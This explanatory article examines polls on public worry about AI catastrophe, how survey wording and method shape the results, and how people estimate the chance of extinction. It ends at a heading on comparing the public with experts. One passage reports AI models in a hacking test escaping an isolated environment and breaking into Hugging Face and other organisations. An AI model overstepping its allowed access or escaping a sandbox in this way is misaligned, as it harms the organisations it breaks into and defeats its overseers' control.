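# Public attitudes toward AI risk and the expectation that scientists will make AI safe

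## What the polls ask about and what it means to expect scientists to solve it

Public attitudes toward AI risk are the views of people outside the field of AI safety on whether artificial intelligence will do very great harm. Polling firms, universities and campaign groups have asked people how much they worry about such harm, how likely they think it is, and whom they trust to prevent it. A common supposition is that people stay calm because they assume scientists will deal with AI as they dealt with earlier dangerous technologies. Whether many people do assume this is an open question, and it is hard to settle from polls because most poll questions address it only indirectly.

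AI safety is research and engineering aimed at preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A non-specialist is anyone who does not work on AI safety, including most of the public and AI researchers who work on other problems, such as machine translation.

### What counts as an AI catastrophe

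An AI catastrophe is harm from AI on the scale of a collapse of civilisation, a permanent loss of human control, or human extinction. The term excludes job losses, faked videos and bad medical advice from a chatbot, though these may well affect how people answer. Extinction is the narrowest form of catastrophe and the one pollsters ask about most often. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans.

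*AI Loss of Control Incident Management (2026)*, a paper on how to respond when AI systems escape control, notes that humanity might survive at the margins even if people could not regain control. Survey questions differ in whether they cover this outcome. In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked Americans about the possibility that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience of a Harvard book talk about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humans. Someone who expects people to survive but permanently lose power to AI would give a lower answer to YouGov's question than to the Harvard one.

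Polls ask about two routes to catastrophe. The first is misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, for example to design a biological weapon. The second is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. In February 2026 the report judged that systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts cases in which people passively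 cede control.

Some poll questions distinguish between people using AI to cause harm and AI causing harm on its own. For the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers asked Americans which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. (An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser.) Other questions combine the two. One item in *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey from the American campaign group Demand Progress, was about AI being "used in ways that are dangerous", and its examples were weapons development and "blackmailing users". The first is misuse by people, but the second is an AI system acting against its own users, so a "yes" could come from either fear.

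A scientific solution would have to address misuse separately from alignment, because a system perfectly aligned with its user's intentions would not protect people from a user who intends a massacre. Preventing misuse calls for other safety work, such as training systems to refuse dangerous requests, and for controls on who gets access.

### How the subject reached the public

People worried about machines taking over long before AI existed. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a society that has destroyed its machines for fear that they would overtake it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, cited the novel when he wrote about machines taking control, in a piece published after his death. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could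 end the human race. Such warnings made headlines, but nobody had used the kind of machine they described.

That changed in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and millions of people began talking to an AI system. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. On 30 May 2023 another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the danger of human extinction from AI a "global priority", along with threats like nuclear war and pandemics. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories the prize-winning AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI,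 Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers kept the statement short to open up discussion, because they thought people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Pollsters have since asked the public about the statement and found wide support for it.

For three years after that, the public case rested mostly on argument. Then, on 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its own models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a test of hacking ability, with some safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. They found a way onto the internet and, according to *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (ABC News, 2026), apparently chose the target themselves to get information that would help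 with the task. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the disclosures that followed. Anthropic, Meta and Google each reported that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, and Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for health statistics. In late September OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and delayed a release.

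None of this was a catastrophe, and people disagree about what it meant. Nate Soares, who has long argued that advanced AI would kill everyone, called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". Industry critics blamed careless security at the companies, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives them some support. In all four of the company's cases, testers had told the model that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that investors take a story about dangerous models as a story about powerful ones. The date matters when comparing polls, because people who answered from July 2026 onwards may have had this news in mind as well as the arguments and films that earlier respondents had to go on.

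### Four claims inside one expectation

The expectation of a scientific solution is the belief that scientists will make AI safe in time, as many people think they did with earlier technologies. It sounds like one belief, but it contains four claims:

1. Technical means can remove the danger.
2. Scientists will find those means.
3. They will find them before irreversible harm occurs.
4. Companies and governments will apply them.

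Suppose that a popular car's brakes sometimes fail and nobody knows why. One owner is sure that engineers will eventually find a fix, but won't drive the car because the next crash may come first. A neighbour expects a quick fix but doubts that the manufacturer will pay for a recall. Another neighbour thinks the whole design is beyond repair. All three would tell a pollster that they lack confidence in the car, though only the third doubts that engineers can fix it.

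The comparison with cars also came up after the Hugging Face incident, when Zahra Timsah, who runs a company that sells AI governance software, told reporters that seat belts, air bags and brakes should be in place "before the car starts driving". Her point bears on the third claim. Engineers can examine a crashed car and improve the next model, but nobody could do the same after an extinction, so the means of preventing one have to arrive before the first failure of that size. The fourth claim is more about politics and business than science. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that loss of control could result from people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. A safety technique that nobody is obliged to use would not prevent that.

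The full expectation is harder to meet than any one of the four claims because it requires all of them to be true. A person who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. That person could truthfully agree both that scientists will probably find a way to make AI safe and that AI will probably not be made safe in time.

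Calm about AI is therefore poor evidence that someone expects scientists to make it safe. They may think AI will never become powerful enough to threaten anyone, or they may not have thought about it. Worry is also poor evidence that someone lacks this expectation, since a patient can dread an operation and still expect the surgeon to succeed. People who do expect scientists to solve the problem may take less care because they are counting on a remedy, a pattern economists call moral hazard.

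People who expect scientists to make AI safe usually base that prediction on a set of past successes, or reference class. The campaigners of 2023 also appealed to the past, but they used examples of political restraint. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, cited international cooperation to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and the pause letter cited human cloning as something society had chosen to hold back from. These examples provide little evidence about whether scientists will find a technical solution.

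### Expecting, trusting and demanding

Surveys tend to conflate three attitudes toward the people who might make AI safe. Expecting scientists to succeed is a prediction. Trusting them is a judgment about their competence, honesty and motives. Demanding that they succeed before development continues is a position on policy.

People can demand proof that AI is safe while doubting that it will come. The signatories of the pause letter wanted powerful systems developed "only once we are confident" that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, because they thought the necessary planning was not happening. In a further statement in September 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, along with strong public support. A person could sign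 that statement whether they expected the consensus in ten years or never. Demand Progress's pollsters asked whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, and the Quinnipiac University Poll offered the option of halting powerful AI until somebody can evaluate its safety. Neither question measures whether respondents expect the proof or the evaluation to come.

Trusting people is also different from expecting them to solve a problem. A patient may trust a doctor completely and know that the illness has no cure. A person who thinks AI executives are greedy may still expect them to make their products safe, because companies lose revenue when their customers die. It also matters whom the pollster names. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about trust in "the leaders of AI companies", and people who distrust those leaders may still think highly of university scientists.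 Two components of trust in scientists that matter for AI are self-correction and prudence. Self-correction is the perceived ability of a science to catch its own mistakes, take responsibility for them and prevent fraud. Prudence is the perceived care scientists take, including over unintended consequences of their work.

### How to read a poll

The first thing to check is how the pollster found the respondents. In a probability sample, the pollster draws them at random from the population, either by telephone or online. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) describes one survey that dialled randomly generated numbers and four that used internet panels whose members were recruited at random, mostly by post. In an opt-in panel, people sign up to take surveys, and the pollster then picks and weights them to resemble the population. For its April 2023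 poll, YouGov drew a random sample from a large government survey, matched panel members to it, and weighted them by age, education, past vote and other traits.

Weighting corrects only for traits the pollster has measured, and it cannot correct for people who click through without reading. Roser cites an opt-in poll on a subject other than AI, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. Not every opt-in result is that far off, but surprising ones deserve extra scrutiny, especially when they concern rare opinions or young adults.

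The margin of error measures how much a poll's result is likely to differ from the true share because of chance in who was selected. For a share p among n randomly chosen respondents, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) at the usual 95% confidence level. About 95 of every 100 such samples would give a result within that distance of the true share. The margin is widest when p is one half. With 2,000 respondents it is then 2.2 percentage points, the figure given in the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). For a subgroup of 200, it is nearly 7 points. The margin on the difference between two separate polls of 2,000 people each is about 3 points, so a two-point change from one year to the next may be due to chance. The formula applies to random samples. Pollsters who use opt-in samples often report a margin too, but it is valid only if matching and weighting have corrected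 for the lack of random selection. No margin of error includes errors caused by bad question wording.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. A closed question offers a fixed list of answers, while an open question lets respondents use their own words. Answers to closed questions are easy to count, but the questions suggest ideas to respondents. YouGov found more concern about human extinction from certain named causes than about human extinction in general, which is illogical because the general case includes every cause. The format in which people give a number can also affect the answers. Kestin and Soares had their audience choose among seven ranges of probability, while the survey of AI researchers from which they adapted the question let people write any figure. Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which excludes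 much of what governments might do, and so part of the fourth claim.

Earlier questions in a poll can influence answers to later ones. After critics objected that its first poll had mentioned "profound risks" before asking about extinction, YouGov changed the order and ran the poll again. It also randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of a question about pausing AI development. The answers barely changed in either test, which is reassuring about those questions but doesn't rule out such effects in others.

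When a survey offers a middle option, such as "equally concerned and excited", many people who would otherwise have picked a side choose it. Roser notes that a smaller share of people report a positive view of AI in these surveys. Two polls can therefore show quite different levels of optimism even if people's opinions haven't changed.

Some respondents will agree with almost any statement out of politeness, haste or lack of a view, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. It can inflate agreement with the CAIS sentence, which Kestin and Soares used word for word as an agree-or-disagree item, and with hopeful statements such as "scientists will find a way to keep AI safe". A pollster can check for it by giving a randomly chosen half of the sample the opposite statement. If 60% of one half agree that scientists will find a way and 60% of the other half agree that they will not, the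 two figures add up to 120%, so a good many answers reflect a habit of agreeing.

Acquiescence is hardest to rule out on subjects people seldom think about, and AI catastrophe may be one of them. Such subjects have low salience, meaning they don't readily come to mind or rank high among a person's concerns. Someone can call extinction from AI a serious worry when a pollster brings it up and then not think about it again for the rest of the year.

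## Polls on how worried people are about AI catastrophe

In September 2026, clear majorities of Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI threatening humanity. In April, fewer than half had told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The hacking incidents that AI companies disclosed from July may have changed some minds, but the pollsters also asked different questions, and wording strongly affects the answers.

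### Worry in September 2026

The highest figure comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September 2026. According to Roser, interviewers asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" They found that 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

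The words "could potentially" cover even very small risks, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could honestly say the possibility concerns them. Roser fairly concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk of AI threatening humanity's survival, but this doesn't tell us whether they think the risk is tiny or enormous.

Quinnipiac asked people whether they worried more about humans misusing AI or about autonomous AI agents, and 52% chose misuse while 33% chose autonomous agents. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity. Interviewers did not read out that last answer, so the share of people who fear neither is probably higher than 2%.

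Many of the 52% who told Quinnipiac that they feared human misuse of AI more than rogue AI may still fear both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. For those in the 52% who fear both, news that scientists had solved alignment would remove only the lesser worry.

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called this "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. These answers are closer to estimates of likelihood than "somewhat concerned" is, but each respondent had to decide what "moderate" meant. It is also hard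 to know how literally to take the 17%, because some people may pick the most extreme answer to show that they feel strongly.

All three polls came just after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development of advanced AI, and Quinnipiac's release mentions recent warnings about rogue agents. About half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26% thought such warnings were marketing. Worry that follows a burst of news can fade, so later polls may find less of it.

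### Whether AI is developing too fast

Answers to questions about the pace of AI development partly reflect worry about catastrophe, but they also reflect many other things. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from a probability panel, conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026. AP-NORC is a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

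People want AI to slow down for many reasons. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried mainly about people losing their jobs, including himself, and described self-driving trucks running day and night. He and someone who fears human extinction could both answer "too fast". About eight in ten of AP-NORC's respondents said that the government should treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The first result is weak evidence that respondents had catastrophe in mind, because few people would call human control unimportant.

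In May, before the summer's hacking incidents, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an Economist/YouGov poll in which an even higher share, 71%, said that AI was moving too fast. The later poll's lower figure is more likely due to differences between the two panels, or in the answers on offer, than to fewer people wanting AI to slow down after the incidents.

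Polls on support for a pause have the same problem. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% of people chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. Public First asked people to choose between a pause and continued development. It found that 48% chose the pause, on the grounds that AI was already "good enough", and 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, found in its 2025 survey that just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

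Support for a pause therefore ranges from 30% to nearly two-thirds. The polls differ in date and method, but part of the reason must be that many people will back a pause when they aren't offered a milder option. CBS News likewise concluded that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it. Nearly three-quarters of the Future of Life Institute's respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, more than supported the pause.

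### Changes since 2023

Since the spring of 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all. The combined share was 43% in a November poll of 1,989 people (YouGov, 2023). By the end of 2024 it had fallen to 36% of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov's *AI* (2026) put it at 45% in a survey of 1,099 citizens that ended on 2 April 2026.

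Worry about extinction fell in 2024 and later recovered, and both changes are larger than chance would readily produce in random samples of that size. YouGov's panel is opt-in, so this holds only if its weighting works. The recovery did not set a new record, at least until the spring of 2026. The share of people who were very concerned was almost the same in April 2023, November 2023 and April 2026, at 18% or 19%.

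The April 2023 and 2026 results are not perfectly comparable. In 2026, the question about extinction was the last of the thirty that YouGov published. It came after questions on deepfakes, harmful weapons and the military use of deadly force, which may have made respondents gloomier. The share who answered "not sure" was also higher in 2026, at 18% compared with 13% in April 2023.

The Pew Research Center has a longer series from a probability panel, but its question covers general unease. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. The jump came between December 2022 and August 2023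 (Pew Research Center, 2026), when ChatGPT was spreading and leading AI scientists and company heads jointly warned of the risk of extinction from AI.

General unease and fear of extinction do not rise and fall together. Pew's measure of general unease hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, while YouGov's measure of fear of extinction fell by seven points. The Bentley-Gallup survey also covers AI's general impact, but its results changed more like YouGov's. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, most of all among young adults. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) also reports growing worry in that age group. More specific worries have grown too. The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac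 University Poll (2026).

Pew's latest wave ended on 28 June 2026, three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so it cannot show how the incidents affected opinion. Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the disclosure. In March, Roser notes, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did. The summer's news of AI systems breaking into other organisations' computers evidently did not change this expectation. People's fears for humanity may still have grown, because a person can find a chatbot useful at work and also worry about what a later system might do.

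The clearest rise in fear is among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Even if each poll had included only 300 liberals, chance alone would seldom move their figure by more than about 8 points, so the 19-point rise is very probably real.

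The two end points do not reveal when liberals changed their minds, but other polls suggest that much of the partisan gap is recent. In YouGov's survey of April 2026, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned about extinction. Pew's June wave had 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited. By September the differences were wider:

- Public First found that 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, against 60% of Donald Trump's voters.
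- AP-NORC found 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying that AI was developing too fast.
- An Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September found 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

These questions differ, and one about "very serious" risks may divide the parties more sharply than one about being somewhat concerned. Still, a widening gap would not be surprising, because President Trump had dismissed warnings about existential risk and opposed slowing AI down because of competition with China, and many voters follow their party's leader. If this is the cause, Republican worry could rise again if party leaders change their position. Some of the calm among conservatives would also reflect loyalty to a politician and have little to do with what they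 think scientists can do.

American results cannot tell us what people think in other countries, where Trump and the big AI companies are less prominent. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in September 2026, after a week of warnings about AI's risks. But worry about AI's "impact" is general nervousness, and doesn't measure how many Britons fear a catastrophe.

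### How the question changes the answer

YouGov found 45% of respondents concerned in April 2026, and Quinnipiac found 73% in September. Part of that 28-point gap comes from how each pollster handled uncertainty rather than a rise in concern. YouGov's online respondents could choose "not sure", and 18% did, while nearly everyone gave Quinnipiac's interviewers an answer. Among YouGov's respondents who took a position, 54% were concerned, which narrows the gap to about 20 points.

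The questions also describe different outcomes. YouGov asks about AI that "will cause" the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asks about AI that "could potentially threaten" its survival, which includes disasters that humanity survives. Two polls are not enough to determine how much of the remaining gap is due to this wording and how much to the events of the summer.

The phrase "how concerned are you about the possibility" is also ambiguous. Some people will take it to mean how much they worry, given how likely they think the outcome is. Others will take it to mean how bad the outcome would be, and for human extinction "very concerned" is then almost the only sensible answer. The question could therefore produce high figures even among people who think extinction from AI is very unlikely.

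In April 2023, eleven days after YouGov first asked its question, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) polled Americans online, partly to replicate YouGov's work, and found much less worry. It used the answers of 2,444 adults to estimate that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects, 21% a fair amount, and fewer than 10% a lot or more. Yet YouGov had just found 46% concerned that AI would end the human race. Both results can be right, as many of the people who said that extinction concerned them may rarely have thought about AI.

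Some respondents are also concerned about almost any threat. YouGov's 2023 survey listed nine possible causes of human extinction, including an alien invasion, and one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine. Only 17% were that concerned about none of them. In 2026 YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. The figure for AI was slightly higher, at 45%, so again a named cause worried people more than the general one. The difference is small enough to be chance, but if it is real, naming AI makes the danger easier to picture.

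The five surveys of general attitudes that Roser compared clearly show that a middle answer attracts respondents. All five found more negative than positive views, but the share of positive views varied widely. Several of the surveys he discusses appear below, along with one from YouGov's opt-in panel. The figures for the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) come from its survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March.

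| Survey in 2026 | What people judged | Negative | Positive | Middle answer, unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 38% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | AI's effect on the country over the next decade | 42% | 17% | 41% |
| YouGov, March–April | AI's effects on society | 46% | 31% | 25% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 53% | 34% | 13% |

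The negative share varies only from 42% to 53%, while the positive share varies from 9% to 34%. The positive share is largest where the last column is smallest. Pew's 37% who feel "equally concerned and excited" probably include many who would say that AI does more good than harm if they had to choose, so Pew's 9% does not measure the share of Americans who expect AI to turn out well.

Strong opinions are more one-sided. In an October 2026 Ipsos survey that Roser cites, 17% of respondents called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". None of these questions mentions catastrophe, so they measure only general nervousness.

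### Who worries more

Differences between social groups are mostly small. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 46% of women and 45% of men were concerned about AI ending the human race. The share was 43% among people under 45, 48% among those aged 45 to 64, and 44% among those over 65. Each age group had about 200 to 300 people, so these gaps could easily be due to chance. Women and men differed more in how they felt about advances in AI in general. 27% of women and 19% of men were scared, while 19% of women and 28% of men were hopeful.

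Graduates and people without a degree were about equally likely to be concerned about extinction from AI (43% and 46%). But graduates were more likely to say they were not concerned (48%, compared with 32% of people without a degree) and less likely to be unsure (10%, compared with 22%). The results don't show whether graduates were more often unconcerned because they trust scientists or because they find the idea far-fetched.

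The largest gap was in the share of respondents who were very concerned, which was 27% among Hispanic respondents, 25% among Black respondents and 14% among white respondents. The Hispanic and Black samples had only about 150 people each, but chance alone would not usually produce a gap this wide. The gap nearly disappears when the "somewhat concerned" are included, because a larger share of white respondents chose that answer.

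In early polls, people who used AI or said they knew a lot about it were more worried than others. In 2023, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all respondents. Familiarity may make the danger more believable, but early ChatGPT users were an unusual group. They may have been younger or have read more about AI, including the warnings. Some people who said they knew a great deal about AI may also have overestimated their knowledge.

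Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online tools for better reasoning, measured how well people's characteristics predict their worry about AI. According to the technical report by Travis M., the study used American data from October 2025 and covered sixteen separate concerns. A regression model that predicted each person's concern score from their characteristics explained 8% of the variance in those scores. Compared with guessing the average score for everyone, using the characteristics shrinks the squared errors by 8% but the typical error by only about 4%, since √0.92 is roughly 0.96, so the characteristics give almost no help in guessing how worried someone is.

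Only spirituality and being a woman meaningfully predicted concern, and both effects were very small. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. This result is closer to the small party gaps in polls from early 2026 than to the wide gaps in polls from that September. The study measured worry across sixteen concerns, including the suffering of AI systems, so its 8% figure may not apply to fear of catastrophe alone.

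### What stated concern leaves out

These polls are good evidence that many Americans do not regard AI catastrophe as absurd. They are much weaker evidence about why others are calm, such as the 38% who told YouGov in April 2026 that they were not very or not at all concerned about AI ending the human race.

Many of these people may doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough to threaten anyone. In the same survey, 27% thought it unlikely that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. When YouGov asked respondents to compare AI with professionals at scientific research, 26% thought AI was already better, and only 28% thought it would be in ten years. People who expect so little progress don't need a scientific solution to feel safe. CBS News found Americans optimistic about scientific advances in AI, but their optimism was about what AI can do for science, not whether scientists can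 control it.

Asking only about extinction can also understate fear of losing control to AI. Among YouGov's respondents, 18% were very concerned about extinction, 57% about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, and 63% about deepfakes. Weaker oversight could mean anything from an algorithm rejecting loan applications to people gradually and permanently handing over control to AI.

Asking people how concerned they are also doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is. Two people can both be "very concerned" although one thinks extinction more likely than not and the other gives it one chance in a hundred. Nor does it measure priorities, because people can tell a pollster they are concerned without giving up anything else. Voters can call AI a grave danger and still choose a candidate over food prices. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing a poll of voters for the American magazine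 The Argument, feared that it would take a crisis to make the issue more salient to the public.

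## How likely people think catastrophe is and how high they rank it

Researchers have put the public's typical estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 15%, 2% and one in 30 million. The last two figures come from the same people, who answered first with a percentage and later with odds. These estimates vary too much for any one of them to represent what the public believes. It is clearer that few people treat the danger as urgent. In early summer 2026, only 6% of American voters put AI among their top two issues.

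### Estimates in percentages and words

Rethink Priorities (2023) obtained the 15% from an online poll of 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, a few days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. The pollsters asked for a percentage and used a statistical model to adjust the answers to match the US population. They estimated that the mean answer among all adults would be 26% and the median 15%. The most common answer would be about 1%, and 13% would say exactly zero.

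A minority of very high answers can pull a mean far above what most people said. In an invented group of 100 people, suppose 55 put the chance of extinction at 1%, 25 at 10% and 20 at 90%. Their mean is (55 × 1 + 25 × 10 + 20 × 90) ÷ 100, or about 21%, while their median is 1%. But the median can jump when a few people near the middle change their minds. If six people moved from 1% to 10%, the median would rise to 10% and the mean by only about half a percentage point.

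The answers in the real poll were less lopsided than this, but many Americans still see almost no chance of extinction. A headline that gives 26% as the chance Americans see would misrepresent their view.

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people to choose from verbal options rather than numbers. It estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. In June, it reported that 66% had chosen "not at all likely" in the April survey. It didn't restate the time frame, but the figure is probably from the ten-year question, where people saw less risk.

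The different deadlines could explain much of the gap between two-thirds of people answering "not at all likely" and a median of 15% two months later. If the risk were the same every year, a 15% chance by 2100 would mean about a 2% chance in the next ten years, which plenty of people would call "not at all likely".

YouGov set no deadline in its April 2023 poll and got much higher figures. According to Rethink Priorities, 44% of YouGov's respondents thought extinction from AI was likely, with 17% calling it very likely and 27% somewhat likely. Some may have been thinking of the very distant future. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race from any cause, 18% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years and 51% within a thousand.

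The most recent of these estimates comes from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, before the summer's hacking incidents came to light, and 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. That share is higher than Rethink Priorities found for the next fifty years and lower than YouGov found with no deadline. The polls' questions differ too much to show whether opinion changed between 2023 and 2026.

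People may also misstate their views for fear of seeming unhinged if they say extinction is likely, or naive if they say it isn't. Rethink Priorities tried to check for this by asking people to guess what share of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while only 9% said they thought so themselves. Some respondents may have kept quiet about their own fears, but they may simply have overestimated other people's.

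### Percentages against odds

The estimates of 2% and one in 30 million come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, alongside a forecasting tournament in 2022. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, described the results in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The graduates first answered in percentages, and their median estimates were a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause.

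The researchers then asked the same graduates again, this time showing them a list of ten events with known probabilities. The list included a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The graduates answered by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median estimate was now 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

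The estimated chance of extinction from AI had fallen from 2% to one in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. With about eight billion people alive, the first estimate amounts to 160 million expected deaths and the second to fewer than 300. A government weighing the cost of safety measures would reach very different decisions depending on which estimate it used.

The researchers had changed two things at once, the form of the answer and the examples, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. In a follow-up they removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger thought these people might be bad at judging rare events, or might only have wanted to say that the risk was very low. Someone who only meant "very low" might answer 1% on one form and one in ten million on another without having changed their mind.

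The word "low" is just as imprecise. Karger recalled a New York Times podcast on which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and extinction. When the interviewer asked whether she meant there was no chance, she put it at perhaps 15%. That is also the median in Rethink Priorities' poll, so some of its respondents may also have considered themselves optimists.

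Examples of rare events can also push an estimate up, so the smaller numbers are not necessarily the sincere ones. In the same interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American would die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000.

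Researchers can check guesses about deaths from bee stings against death records, but no such records exist for human extinction. Karger explained in the same interview that it is hard to tell who judged a rare event well, even after the fact. If an event with a one-in-a-billion chance doesn't happen, researchers still can't tell from that whether a guess of 1% or a guess of one in a million was closer.

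The graduates' other answers suggest that they did not base their numbers on a picture of the future. The Forecasting Research Institute and Bridget Williams report that the graduates' median estimate for the year of human extinction was 2500, and their median estimate of how many people are still to be born was 9 billion. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, the world would reach 9 billion births in about 70 years, long before 2500. The two medians may come from different people, but a typical respondent who had thought through either answer would probably have given a much larger number of births.

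The gap between 15% and 2% is harder to explain, because both groups gave percentages for the same deadline. Rethink Priorities adjusted its results to represent all American adults, while the institute surveyed only graduates, probably before the release of ChatGPT. Rethink Priorities also showed its respondents the Center for AI Safety's statement, which may have raised the estimates of anyone who read it before answering.

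### Comparing the public with experts

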